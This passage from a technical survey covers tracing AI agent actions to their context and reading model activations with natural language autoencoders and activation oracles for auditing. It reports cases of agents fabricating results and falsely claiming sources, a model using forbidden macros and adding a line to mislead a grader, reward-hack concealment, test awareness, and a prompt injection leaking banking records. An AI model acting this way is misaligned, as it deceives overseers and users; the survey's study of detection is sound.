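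Trinh and colleagues tested this in July 2026 by controlling what the models had learned. They further trained Llama 3 8B and two Qwen3 models on a collection of cybersecurity documents and left a second collection out of the training. They then wrote contexts for 1,987 multiple-choice questions, with each context combining three passages from the first collection and three from the second. The training worked, raising accuracy without any context from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B.

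The researchers used ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley to score the passages before and after this training. The rankings changed considerably. Agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale that gives most weight to the top places and where 1 means identical rankings. Scores also fell for the three methods that use the log-probability of the answer, but changed only slightly for TokenShapley, which compares the model's internal states. The paper reports no comparison with models trained on unrelated text, so some of the change in ranking may come from further training of any kind.

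The study then tested whether the scores could identify which passages came from the training documents. The best result was 52% correct, when guessing would give 50%. This is weaker evidence against the methods than it sounds, because none of them was designed to label passages this way. The researchers had to convert the scores into labels with simple rules, such as treating a passage with a below-average share of the credit as already known. But a passage can get a small share for other reasons, such as being useless for the question.

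Duplicated information also affected the results. When the original Qwen3 32B was given only the passage that ContextCite ranked first, it achieved 57% of the accuracy gain from the full context. Removing that passage from the full context lost just 7% of the gain, presumably because other passages could replace it. For TracLLM's top passage, the figures were 86% and 25%. TracLLM also scores each passage on its own, by comparing the answer's log-probability given only that passage with its log-probability given no context. On this measure, both copies of the traveller's limit would get a high score.

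Trinh and colleagues call low scores for such passages unfaithful, arguing that a passage containing the answer still contributes when the model already knows the answer. The ContextCite paper had already called this behaviour unintuitive but consistent with its definition, since the model doesn't rely on the passage. The definition seems reasonable for finding out what would have changed the answer, but it is a poor basis for deleting "unused" documents, because a reader may need them to check the answer.

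Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tried to tell whether a model had used the retrieved passages or its memory by changing facts instead of removing them. They replaced a number, usually a year, in every retrieved passage and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages, and if it gave the original, it had relied on memory. Across six small models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of classifiable answers came from memory. Four of the models cited a passage for these answers about as often as for the others.

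ContextCite could not distinguish answers from memory from answers based on the passages. Given one of each, its scores would identify which was which 50.7% of the time, although the test included only 35 answers from memory. Leave-one-out removal reached between 54% and 67%, depending on the model. Abbas and colleagues suggest that removing a passage takes away support for every possible answer, while changing the fact makes the model choose between two answers. The most successful signal compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, and averaged 79%. But it mostly detected what the model had memorized. One model could answer 220 of the questions without any passages, but it still followed the altered passages on 191 of them.

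Such edits have to be believable. The same model answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when the false year was two to five years off, and in 16.3% when it was more than a century off.

### Reading a low score

A note can also score low because the measurement holds fixed some earlier text that the agent based on it. Suppose the agent writes "The limit is €120, so the hotel by the tram is best" and then makes the booking request. To score only the request, ContextCite keeps that sentence in place while it removes notes. The agent can still see the limit without the March note, so the note looks irrelevant even though the sentence came from it. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that a score has no meaning until one specifies what the method held fixed. The developer could score the sentence and the request together, but in a long run the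 influence may pass through many such texts.

| Possible reason for a low score | Follow-up test |
|---|---|
| The source had no effect | Supply it without the other sources and see whether the output becomes more likely |
| Another source contains the same information | Remove all the copies together |
| The model would have produced the output anyway | Change the information in every copy and run the model again |
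| The influence passed through text the model wrote earlier | Score that text as well |

The model can't have learned this traveller's price limit in training, but it may choose cheap hotels by default, in which case removing the limit would change little. Changing €120 to €180 in every note would be a better test. If the agent still chose the distant hotel across several runs, the next step would be to investigate whether it chooses cheap hotels by default.

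## Tracing an agent's action back through its history

*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic attribution" for finding the parts of an agent's history that led to an action, whether or not anything went wrong. In its example, a customer asks an online shop's service agent about a delayed delivery, and the agent issues a refund. Software that searches for failures would find nothing, because the customer is pleased and no tool reports an error. The agent's memory showed that earlier refunds had earned high scores, and this influenced the agent more than the customer's actual question did.

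ContextCite could score that memory too, but it treats the context as an unordered collection of passages. In an agent's history, a retrieved note may lead to a plan, and the plan to a tool call. Qian and colleagues use this order to narrow the search before they test individual sentences.

### Scoring each step

Their method divides the history into components. Each component is a single user message, retrieved memory, thought, tool call or tool result. The software gives the model only the first component and calculates the log-probability of the action the agent eventually took. It then adds the next component and calculates again, until it has revealed the whole history:

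ψᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ)

Here *a* is the recorded action and C₁ to Cᵢ are the components revealed so far. The score of a component is the gain in log-probability when it appears:

gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

With invented probabilities, the refund might look like this:

| Component revealed | Probability of the refund | Log-probability | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Developer's instructions | 0.02 | −3.91 | |
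| Customer's question about the delay | 0.04 | −3.22 | 0.69 |
| Retrieved memory | 0.60 | −0.51 | 2.71 |
| Delivery status | 0.70 | −0.36 | 0.15 |

The memory has by far the largest gain, so the method selects it for closer study. The instructions get no score because nothing comes before them.

The gains depend on the order of the components. If the agent had retrieved the same memory twice, stepwise scoring would give the first copy nearly all the credit, whereas leave-one-out removal would give almost none to either. Stepwise scoring has more trouble with components that work only in combination. Suppose the instructions told the agent to refund any order more than ten days late, and the delivery status then showed a delay of twelve days. The probability of a refund would jump when the status appeared, so stepwise scoring would credit the jump to the status alone. Leave-one-out removal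 would credit both the rule and the status, because removing either would make the refund less likely.

### Testing the sentences

A selected component may be several pages long, so the second stage scores each of its sentences in two ways. In these formulas, *H* is the history up to and including the selected component, and *s* is the sentence:

Drop(s) = log p(a | H) − log p(a | H without s)

Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | H)

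Drop is ordinary leave-one-out removal. Hold measures how well the sentence supports the action by itself, with the rest of the history removed. The method adds the two, and the term they share cancels out:

score(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | H without s)

The score therefore compares how likely the action is given only the sentence with how likely it is given everything except the sentence. For example, the retrieved memory might contain two sentences, one about an earlier refund and one about how the customer likes to be contacted.

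| Sentence | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Drop | Hold | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "An earlier refund got a high score." | 0.04 | 0.20 | 2.71 | −1.10 | 1.61 |
| "This customer prefers email." | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.00 | −3.40 | −3.40 |

Hold helps with duplicates. If the memory contained the refund sentence twice, each copy would have a Drop of zero but a Hold of −1.10, still well above that of the sentence about email.

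However, a lone sentence with no customer, instructions or tools is an unusual input for an agent, and the model may respond to it differently than it would in a normal run. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to removal methods in general. It calls an attribution faithful only if the scores predict the effects of changing the input and the model has been trained on inputs changed in that way.

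### Eight constructed runs

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs by an agent based on Llama-3.1-70B. They wrote seven of the tasks and took the other from an existing benchmark. The agent behaved properly in four runs and did something undesirable without triggering an error in the other four. The scores were calculated using probabilities from the same Llama model that had taken the actions.

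In a run that closely resembles the refund case, a family finance assistant instructed to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring component was an earlier message in which the user said an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800. That one good outcome seems to have outweighed the agent's instructions.

In another run, the agent searched for a report and failed to find it. It then claimed to have found "alternative sources" and wrote a training manual based on the report's findings. The scores were highest for the user's description of the report, rather than for any search result. This gave a developer reason to doubt the agent's account, but so did the failed searches in the transcript.

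The results can also be indirect. In one example, a fitness agent recommended gentle exercises because the user had injured a knee. The top-ranked component was the agent's own earlier reply, in which it had switched to a safer plan, not the user's message reporting the injury. An investigator would have had to go back one more step to find the origin of the advice.

To measure accuracy, five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only the sentences all five had marked. The method's top-ranked sentence was one of these in 93.75% of cases, compared with 81.25% for both leave-one-out removal and ContextCite. These figures equal 15 and 13 out of 16, so the test may have covered only 16 components, two from each of the eight runs. If so, the method was right on two more components than either older method.

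The test also covers only the second stage. The annotators' sentences and the method's ranking both came from components the first stage had already selected, so the figure doesn't measure how often the first stage selected the right ones.

### The Huawei benchmark

In August 2026, Chen, Sun and colleagues at Huawei tested the first stage on a much larger scale in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*. They built a benchmark of 1,351 runs from three sets of agent tests, many of which include attempts to manipulate the agent. The benchmark covers ordinary actions that advance the user's task, unsafe actions and refusals. In one run, an instruction stored in the agent's memory later caused it to disclose banking records.

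Each run has one component labelled as the main cause. A language model helped write the labels. Software checked them for formal errors, such as a cause that came after its effect, and a model reviewed their content. The paper's introduction also mentions human review, but its description of the procedure includes only the automatic steps.

Chen and colleagues compared stepwise scoring with removing whole components. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first in the 1,349 runs they scored.

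| Type of action | Runs | Stepwise scoring | Removal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary action | 409 | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusal | 409 | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 1,349 | 36.9% | 53.7% |

Neither method is better for every type. The user's request often causes an ordinary action, and the agent's later plans and tool calls tend to repeat that request. Removing it may therefore change little, while stepwise scoring credits its first appearance. This probably explains some of the difference, though the paper doesn't test it.

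Distance matters even more. Chen and colleagues count the distance as 1 if the cause comes immediately before the action.

| Type of action | Distance | Runs | Stepwise scoring | Removal |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary action | 1 | 117 | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary action | 2 or more | 292 | 46.9% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe action | 1 | 189 | 41.3% | 85.2% |
| Unsafe action | 2 or more | 342 | 30.1% | 36.8% |
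| Refusal | 1 | 205 | 18.0% | 94.6% |
| Refusal | 2 or more | 204 | 12.7% | 44.6% |

The perfect scores in the first row mean little, because usually only the system prompt and the user's request came before the action. Adding up the rows shows that removal leads overall only because it did better at short distances. It found the cause in about 92% of the runs where the cause came immediately before the action, compared with 45% for stepwise scoring. In the other 838 runs, removal found it in 30% and stepwise scoring in 32%.

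The paper doesn't make this comparison, but by its counts, a rule that always chose the component just before the action would have been right in 511 of the 1,349 runs (37.9%), slightly more often than stepwise scoring. The long-distance results are the relevant ones for an investigator who suspects an old memory, and in those runs both methods were wrong about two thirds of the time.

In some unsafe runs, labels also mark the steps that gradually influenced the agent on an attacker's behalf and the steps that then carried out the unsafe action. Removal was better at finding the steps that carried out the action in all three sets of tests. Stepwise scoring was better at finding the attacker's steps in two sets, but in the third it never ranked one among its top three components.

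### Why 0.9375 and 36.9% are not comparable

The two papers measured different things, so their results don't show that the method of Qian and colleagues worked on eight convenient examples and then failed on a realistic benchmark.

| | Qian and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the method ranked | Sentences in components it had already selected | All earlier components in the run |
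| What counted as correct | Any sentence that all five annotators had marked | The one component labelled as the main cause |
| Runs | Eight, mostly written for the test | 1,351 from existing tests of agents |
| Source of the labels | Five people | A language model, with checks |
| Model that calculated the scores | The model that had acted | Not named |

The 0.9375 figure is for the sentence stage, and the 36.9% figure is for the stage before it, which picks the component. If that earlier stage picks the wrong component, even a perfect sentence stage can't find the right sentence, so users of the full method should expect errors from both stages. Neither paper measured how often the two stages together find the right sentence in an ordinary run.

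The missing name in the last row also matters because Chen and colleagues may have used one model to score actions that other models took. If so, some of the errors may come from differences between the models rather than a fault in the method.

### Different sources for different questions

An action usually involves several decisions, and each can have its own source. In the Lisbon booking, the choice of hotel came from the March price limit, but the dates came from the traveller's request, and the agent's permission to book may have come from the developer's instructions. A method that returns one main cause can identify only one of these sources, and the investigator can't choose which.

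*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attribution method that takes the auditor's question as part of its input. In the paper's example, an airline agent cancels a reservation. If the auditor asks which policy governed the cancellation, the source is a rule in the agent's instructions. If the auditor asks where the reservation number came from, the source is the customer's request. The method should also return the steps that carried the information from its source to the action.

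A3Bench tests this with 1,396 questions about recorded runs. The questions are of four kinds: which policy an action was based on, where a value in a tool call came from, how an earlier failure led to the action, and what led to an unsafe action. Each question has one labelled source. GPT-5.6 drafted the labels, and people checked and corrected them.

### Ranking sources with small substitute models

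Most of the runs in A3Bench came from GPT-4.1, a commercial model whose internals outsiders can't inspect. For the analysis, Liu and colleagues replaced it with three small open models of two to three billion parameters. These models read the recorded history, and the software ranks its parts without contacting GPT-4.1.

The software first writes an alternative to the recorded action that leaves out whatever the question is about. For a question about a reservation number, the alternative is to act without committing to that number. It then shows the substitute both actions as options A and B and measures how strongly the model prefers the recorded one. Because a model may favour a letter regardless of its content, the software swaps the options and averages the two results:

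J = ½(M₁ + M₂)

M₁ and M₂ are the differences between the model's scores for the recorded action and the alternative in the two orders. A backward pass, the calculation normally used in training, then gives the sensitivity of J to every token at once. For token *i*, with the list of numbers eᵢ representing it at the model's input, the sensitivity is

aᵢ = ‖∇J with respect to eᵢ‖₁

This is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. A token can have a high sensitivity for reasons unrelated to the question, so the software gives more weight to tokens that resemble the question's words:

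wᵢ = aᵢ · exp(Rᵢ / T)

Rᵢ is the similarity between the token and the question, and T controls how much similarity counts. Finally, the software adds up the weights in each part of the history and divides each sum by the square root of the number of tokens in that part, so that long passages don't score higher just because they are long.

The calculation takes two forward passes, one for each order of the options, and one backward pass. The other methods have to run the model again for each change to the history. These are the results on 1,041 questions with Granite 3.3-2B, one of the three substitutes:

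| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Seconds per question | Labelled source ranked first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ContextCite | 64 | 0 | 16.0 | 37.6% |
| Leave-one-out removal | 41.2 | 0 | 12.9 | 32.5% |
| Stepwise scoring | 41.2 | 0 | 7.1 | 0.1% |
| Question-based ranking | 2 | 1 | 2.8 | 57.3% |

The comparison favours the new method because the other three methods received the action but not the question. The results also depend on the substitute model. With Qwen3.5-2B, leave-one-out removal ranked the correct source first in 45.2% of cases, compared with 37.8% for the new method, although the new method ranked it in the top three more often.

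Stepwise scoring with Granite almost never ranked the labelled source first, but ranked it in the top three in 41.9% of cases. It may have ranked a component near the start of the run first instead, since early text makes any reply in the agent's usual style more likely. The same effect could explain the poor results for refusals in the Huawei benchmark.

To check that the rankings depended on the question, Liu and colleagues kept the run and the action the same and changed only the question. They measured the average reciprocal rank of the original source, which is 1 if the source always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Across 40 runs, the average fell from 0.671 with the original question to 0.510 with a vague one and 0.355 with a question about something else. For that last question's own source, the average was 0.695, so the rankings had changed to match the new subject.

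### The comparison with frontier models

The full system combines the three substitutes. If all three rank the same source first, the system accepts it. This happened for 38% of questions, and the accepted source was correct in 77% of those cases. Otherwise, a fourth small model chooses among the candidates that any of the three ranked in its top three. The full system uses six forward and three backward passes, plus the fourth model's work when it is needed.

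It identified the labelled source for 64.5% of questions (95% confidence interval 61.2% to 67.8%). Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of four commercial models, was given the whole run and identified the source for 60.4% (57.3% to 63.6%), so the intervals overlap. Claude was slightly better at recovering the steps between source and action. The substitutes took 7.4 seconds per question and the commercial models took 10.5 to 36.9 seconds, though the commercial models' times include remote service delays. The commercial models were older than GPT-5.6, which the researchers used to draft the labels, so a newer model might have done better.

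The averages hide large differences between kinds of question:

| Question | Substitute models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Which policy did the action rest on? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| How did an earlier failure lead to the action? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to the unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The second row is the most important for an agent with a memory, since an investigator will often want to know where a price limit or an address came from. In 73.3% of their errors on these questions, the substitutes chose a later mention of the value instead of its origin. In one run, a customer asked a shop's agent to find their new address in past orders. The postcode first appeared when the agent opened an order at step 12, but the system chose step 17, where the agent used the postcode for something else. A plain text search for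 the postcode would have found step 12, but it would be less reliable for a value that appears several times before anyone decides to use it.

### What the labels measure

Accuracy on these benchmarks means agreement with a person or model that read the transcript and judged what explained the action. That reader cannot see the acting model's calculations. In the refund case, one reader might reasonably blame the memory of high scores and another the customer's complaint.

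At least one A3Bench reviewer questioned the label on 246 of the 1,396 items (17.6%), in every case because another source was plausible. The researchers settled these disagreements by discussion. When they excluded the disputed items, the substitutes' lead over Claude shrank from 4.0 to 2.5 percentage points. On the remaining items, Claude led 66.4% to 65.0% if the four kinds of question counted equally. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their runs have other plausible explanations, but their format allows only one main cause per run.

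For 255 of the questions, the acting model was Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, so Liu and colleagues could compare it with substitutes. Granite models were much less likely than Qwen to repeat the recorded actions, yet they ranked the labelled sources higher than Qwen did. Liu and colleagues see this as encouraging because a substitute doesn't have to imitate the agent. But if the scores measured what caused the acting model's actions, we would expect Qwen to have an advantage. The scores seem instead to measure which text makes the action understandable to a reader, which is also what the labels record.

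Liu and colleagues carefully distinguish their task, tracing an action through the visible history, from explaining the model's internal calculations. Similar caution applies to *AgentDoG* (2026), which uses the method of Qian and colleagues with a separate model trained to recognise unsafe behaviour by agents.

Such a trace is still useful to an auditor who asks which policy permitted a cancellation, because the auditor mainly needs to find the policy and check that it applies. But the visible logic of the run is not enough to determine whether deleting a memory would prevent the next unjustified refund.

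Asking the acting model which input led to its action doesn't solve the problem either. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B groups of documents on 200 disputed questions and asked which document's removal would change its answer the most. The model picked the correct document in 26% of cases, compared with roughly 11% for guessing. The test was hard because the documents barely changed this model's answers on average, and the differences between their effects may have been tiny.

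A judge that works only from records can be allowed to answer that it doesn't know. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) used a language model to judge 8,000 runs by coding agents with memory. The judge could count a memory as used only if the agent's action depended on a detail that nothing else in the context explained, or if the agent credited the memory or changed direction immediately after reading it. By this standard, the agents left between 51% and 80% of the relevant memories unused, depending on the memory system. The agents acted on 714 memories, and the judge couldn't determine the effect of 213 of them. Xu and colleagues say that their verdicts describe observed behaviour, not what would have happened without the memory.

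### Running the agent again

A developer who can't see a commercial model's internals can usually rerun the model with and without the memory. This takes more model calls than using a substitute model, but it tests the model that acted. If the agent issued 30 refunds in 50 runs with the memory and 2 in 50 runs without it, the memory almost certainly mattered.

Running the agent forward also reveals effects that scoring a fixed action misses. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes a search agent that had to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. One passage identified the governor as Linda Lingle but didn't mention her party. Without that passage, the agent would not have known whom to search for next.

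The researchers deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and reran the rest of the search. The effect of deletion had almost no correlation (−0.026) with how much the document alone helped a model answer the question. About 36% of the documents seemed useless alone but had a positive effect in the run. This figure needs cautious interpretation because only 3.3% of the documents helped on their own, which left the two measures little room to agree. On average, deleting a document improved the final answer very slightly, so some of the apparent effects may come from disturbing the search.

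When a developer restarts a run from an early step, the agent also remakes all its later decisions, so the outcome may change even if the early step was irrelevant. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) addresses this problem with software that restarts the run many times from each step and selects the latest step from which a new attempt still clearly changes the outcome. In an example where a hidden instruction causes a refund, the selected step is the agent's decision to issue the refund, not the tool call that carries it out. The software can also edit the history at that step, for example to remove a memory.

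Shah tested the method on simulations with known causes, which is a stronger test than comparing its results with a reader's opinion. The method found the decisive step in a three-step simulation. In another simulation, the failure happened only when two steps both went wrong, and a version of the method that divides blame among steps gave them scores of 0.44 and 0.45. These simulations are far simpler than a real agent. The demonstrations also used mock tools, whereas repeating the refund call 50 times with the real payment tool could refund the customer 50 times.

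## Natural language autoencoders: reading a model's internal state

Rerunning an agent can show that a memory mattered, but not how the model processed it, and the transcript may not show this either. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The transcript contains both numbers, but a reader can't tell whether Claude overlooked the tool's result, rejected it or chose to hide it.

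A model outputs only tokens, and the calculations behind them stay in its activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate an activation into English. An autoencoder compresses data and then restores it. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the compressed form is a short text.

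### Describing and rebuilding an activation

An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of that activation. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an estimate of the activation. If the description leaves out something important, the estimate will be a poor match.

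Training adjusts both models to reduce the average squared distance between the original activation *h* and the rebuilt one:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here *z* is the verbaliser's description, AR(z) is the reconstructor's output, and E is the average over activations from a large collection of text and the descriptions the verbaliser writes. The reconstructor is trained with ordinary regression to bring its output closer to *h*. The verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the higher-reward ones more likely.

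Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

The FVE would be 0 for a reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average activation, h̄, and 1 for a perfect reconstructor. If always returning the average gave an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.70. Anthropic's NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

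The formula doesn't require the description to be readable or true. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. For each summary, Claude read the text before an activation and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. This stage alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its initial style.

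### What the descriptions showed about 491

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to the tokens of the arithmetic transcript. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before the tool ran, then relied on that answer instead of the tool's result. References to deception appeared only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that Claude had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive the user.

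They checked this account with an attribution graph, a separate method that estimates how features inside a model affect its output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Claude read the problem, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that was active at the tool's result. A trace would have shown 492 in the context window but not the source of Claude's answer, because no tool or memory store had supplied that answer.

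Researchers can also test a description by editing it. In one experiment, Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to Claude's own activation. With a strong enough change, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

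### Use in audits

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before Claude switched to it, and before anything in the prompt obviously suggested it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples.

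In a training run of Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions forbade macros. The model used one anyway and added the line `No_macro_used=True`. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's internal state presented the line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about grading.

Anthropic also looked for unspoken signs that Claude had recognised a test. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript's responses and flagged the transcript if the description of any token indicated that Claude was being evaluated. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, Claude never mentioned a test in writing. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. The percentages are useful mainly for comparisons. On a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the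 method flagged fewer transcripts than a search for written mentions did, because the 50 random tokens often missed the relevant passage.

A more controlled test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in its reward system and to conceal this. AI auditors with an NLA could find the cause of its behavior without seeing the training data. But when the auditors could search only the pretraining documents, which included a made-up paper about the flaws, the search was enough to find the cause and the NLA didn't improve the results. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not the reward system behind them, so an auditor who reads the wrong layer could miss the cause.

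### False statements in the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stays roughly flat during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were related to the text in this way.

Claims about a general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. If an NLA were applied to the travel agent's activations as the agent booked the distant hotel, repeated references to a tight budget would be more reliable than a single mention of €120.

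The reconstructor offers a weaker check, because deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The difference is too noisy to settle individual cases. All these checks apply to claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original, but claims about the model's reasoning cannot be checked that way.

### Hidden knowledge, hints and fabrication

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing published three tests that resemble an auditor's work and have known answers. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

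The first test is for knowledge that a model has but can't report reliably. The researchers collected 901 blog posts by writers of known age, 996 book excerpts from 1700 to 1920, and 849 English essays by writers with nine native languages. They removed any text that gave away the answer. They then asked Qwen, in 32 wordings, to identify the writer's age group, the period or the native language. For almost every wording, Qwen did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself.

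The advantage may disappear with a stronger reader. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both had only the text. An auditor with access to a strong model might therefore learn as much by asking it to read the transcript.

In the second test, the task is to tell whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Qwen saw 31 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square marked the correct option in the first 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. The hint counted as the cause if Qwen chose the marked option but answered correctly without the square, and not if it gave the same wrong answer both times. The researchers asked each question five times in each version and kept only cases where at least four of the five answers agreed. This left 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty. A language model then read the NLA's description at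 the final square and estimated whether the hint had mattered.

The third test covers silent fabrication, a serious problem for agents. Qwen received 62 clerical tasks, such as looking up an identifier or finding a citation, that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken. The researchers kept the cases where it reliably invented a result without admitting it, and checked whether descriptions of the invented passage contained phrases such as "mock license records". The judging method gave false alarms on about 1% of transcripts without fabrication. But results varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

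### Covering long transcripts

Anthropic's NLA generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore consider it impractical to run the NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, a length that agent runs often exceed.

Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average:

h̄(t) = (1/w) Σ h(t−i) / ‖h(t−i)‖, for i from 0 to w − 1

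With *w* = 64, a transcript of 6,400 tokens needs 100 descriptions instead of 6,400. Averaging weakens a signal that occurs at one token but preserves one that runs through the whole window. For models trained to hide a secret word, the NLA found the word less often as the window grew, because the evidence was strongest at the start of the model's reply. It detected fabricated results more often as the window grew, until the window became longer than the fabricated passage. Some training on activations averaged over windows of 4 to 256 tokens improved the detection of secret words in wide windows.

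The researchers also built an improved NLA with three other changes. It reads activations from 28 layers instead of one, receives a weighted summary of earlier tokens, and has a short final training phase in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewards true claims and penalises false ones. This NLA beat the original on most tests, and the final phase substantially increased the share of accurate claims. When the researchers rewarded accuracy throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For example, the NLA described an announcement about a Korean language programme as an "academic event or presentation announcement".

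An auditor can also save money by reading fewer tokens. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, generated 4.7 million descriptions to find out which tokens were worth reading. A simple ranking based on a token's position and on who wrote that part of the conversation usually beat signals from the model's own calculations. On three of four datasets, reading 5% of tokens achieved 95.8% of the success rate of reading them all. The task may have been easier than in practice, because the threat was in a fixed part of the conversation in each dataset, while a malicious instruction in an agent's context could be in any web page or note.

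An NLA might add useful information when an agent reads such a page. In the same study, on one set of prompts with hidden instructions, NLA descriptions mentioned the threat 13 to 66 times as often at tokens inside the injected instruction as at those outside it.

### When longer training hurts

Bazzani and Mossing saw large gains in the NLA's usefulness on every test during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the test results diverged, even though the reconstructions kept improving until round 500.

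| What the NLA had to reveal | After round 100 |
|---|---|
| A secret word | Kept improving for most of training |
| A concept the researchers had added to the activations | Kept improving for most of training |
| Whether a hint had caused an answer | No further improvement |
| The age of a blog's author | No further improvement |
| The period of a book | Declined |
| The method behind an answer to a maths problem | Declined |

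For the last two rows, the researchers suggest that the NLA dropped information useful to an auditor but of little use for the reconstruction, and replaced it with details that improved the score. If so, a developer who chose the version with the highest FVE could end up with a worse auditing tool.

For the hint test, they suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), from the previous month, found contrary evidence in a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could detect whether the hint had caused the answer, but the NLAs' descriptions never mentioned the hint. At least in these two models, the activations contained the information and the verbaliser omitted it.

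### Activation oracles

An auditor with a specific question can use an activation oracle instead. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to accept activations as part of a prompt and answer questions about them. The prompt contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

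h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

An oracle learns from questions with known answers, whereas an NLA learns by rebuilding activations. The oracle's training set of about a million examples covered hidden system prompts, simple classifications, and predictions of the words before or after an activation. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model. The main training of an NLA for the larger Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

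Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models modified to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracles named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. The oracles had not been trained on activations from such models.

The question can mislead an oracle. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may guess a plausible answer from the question. An NLA isn't given a question, so if it mentions Russian, that is stronger evidence that the model thinks the user is Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by about 10%.

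In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce invented and vague answers. Their most effective change was to train the oracle on questions about what a model would write next in its reasoning, using activations from the part the model had already written. Together, their changes raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

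The researchers also recommend asking the same question several times. On a secret-word task, single answers were correct 46.6% of the time. When the researchers accepted only answers given in at least eight of ten attempts, 94.3% were correct, but only 19.4% of the items had such an answer. Requiring agreement helps with random errors, but an oracle could still give the same wrong answer all ten times.

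### Restating nearby text

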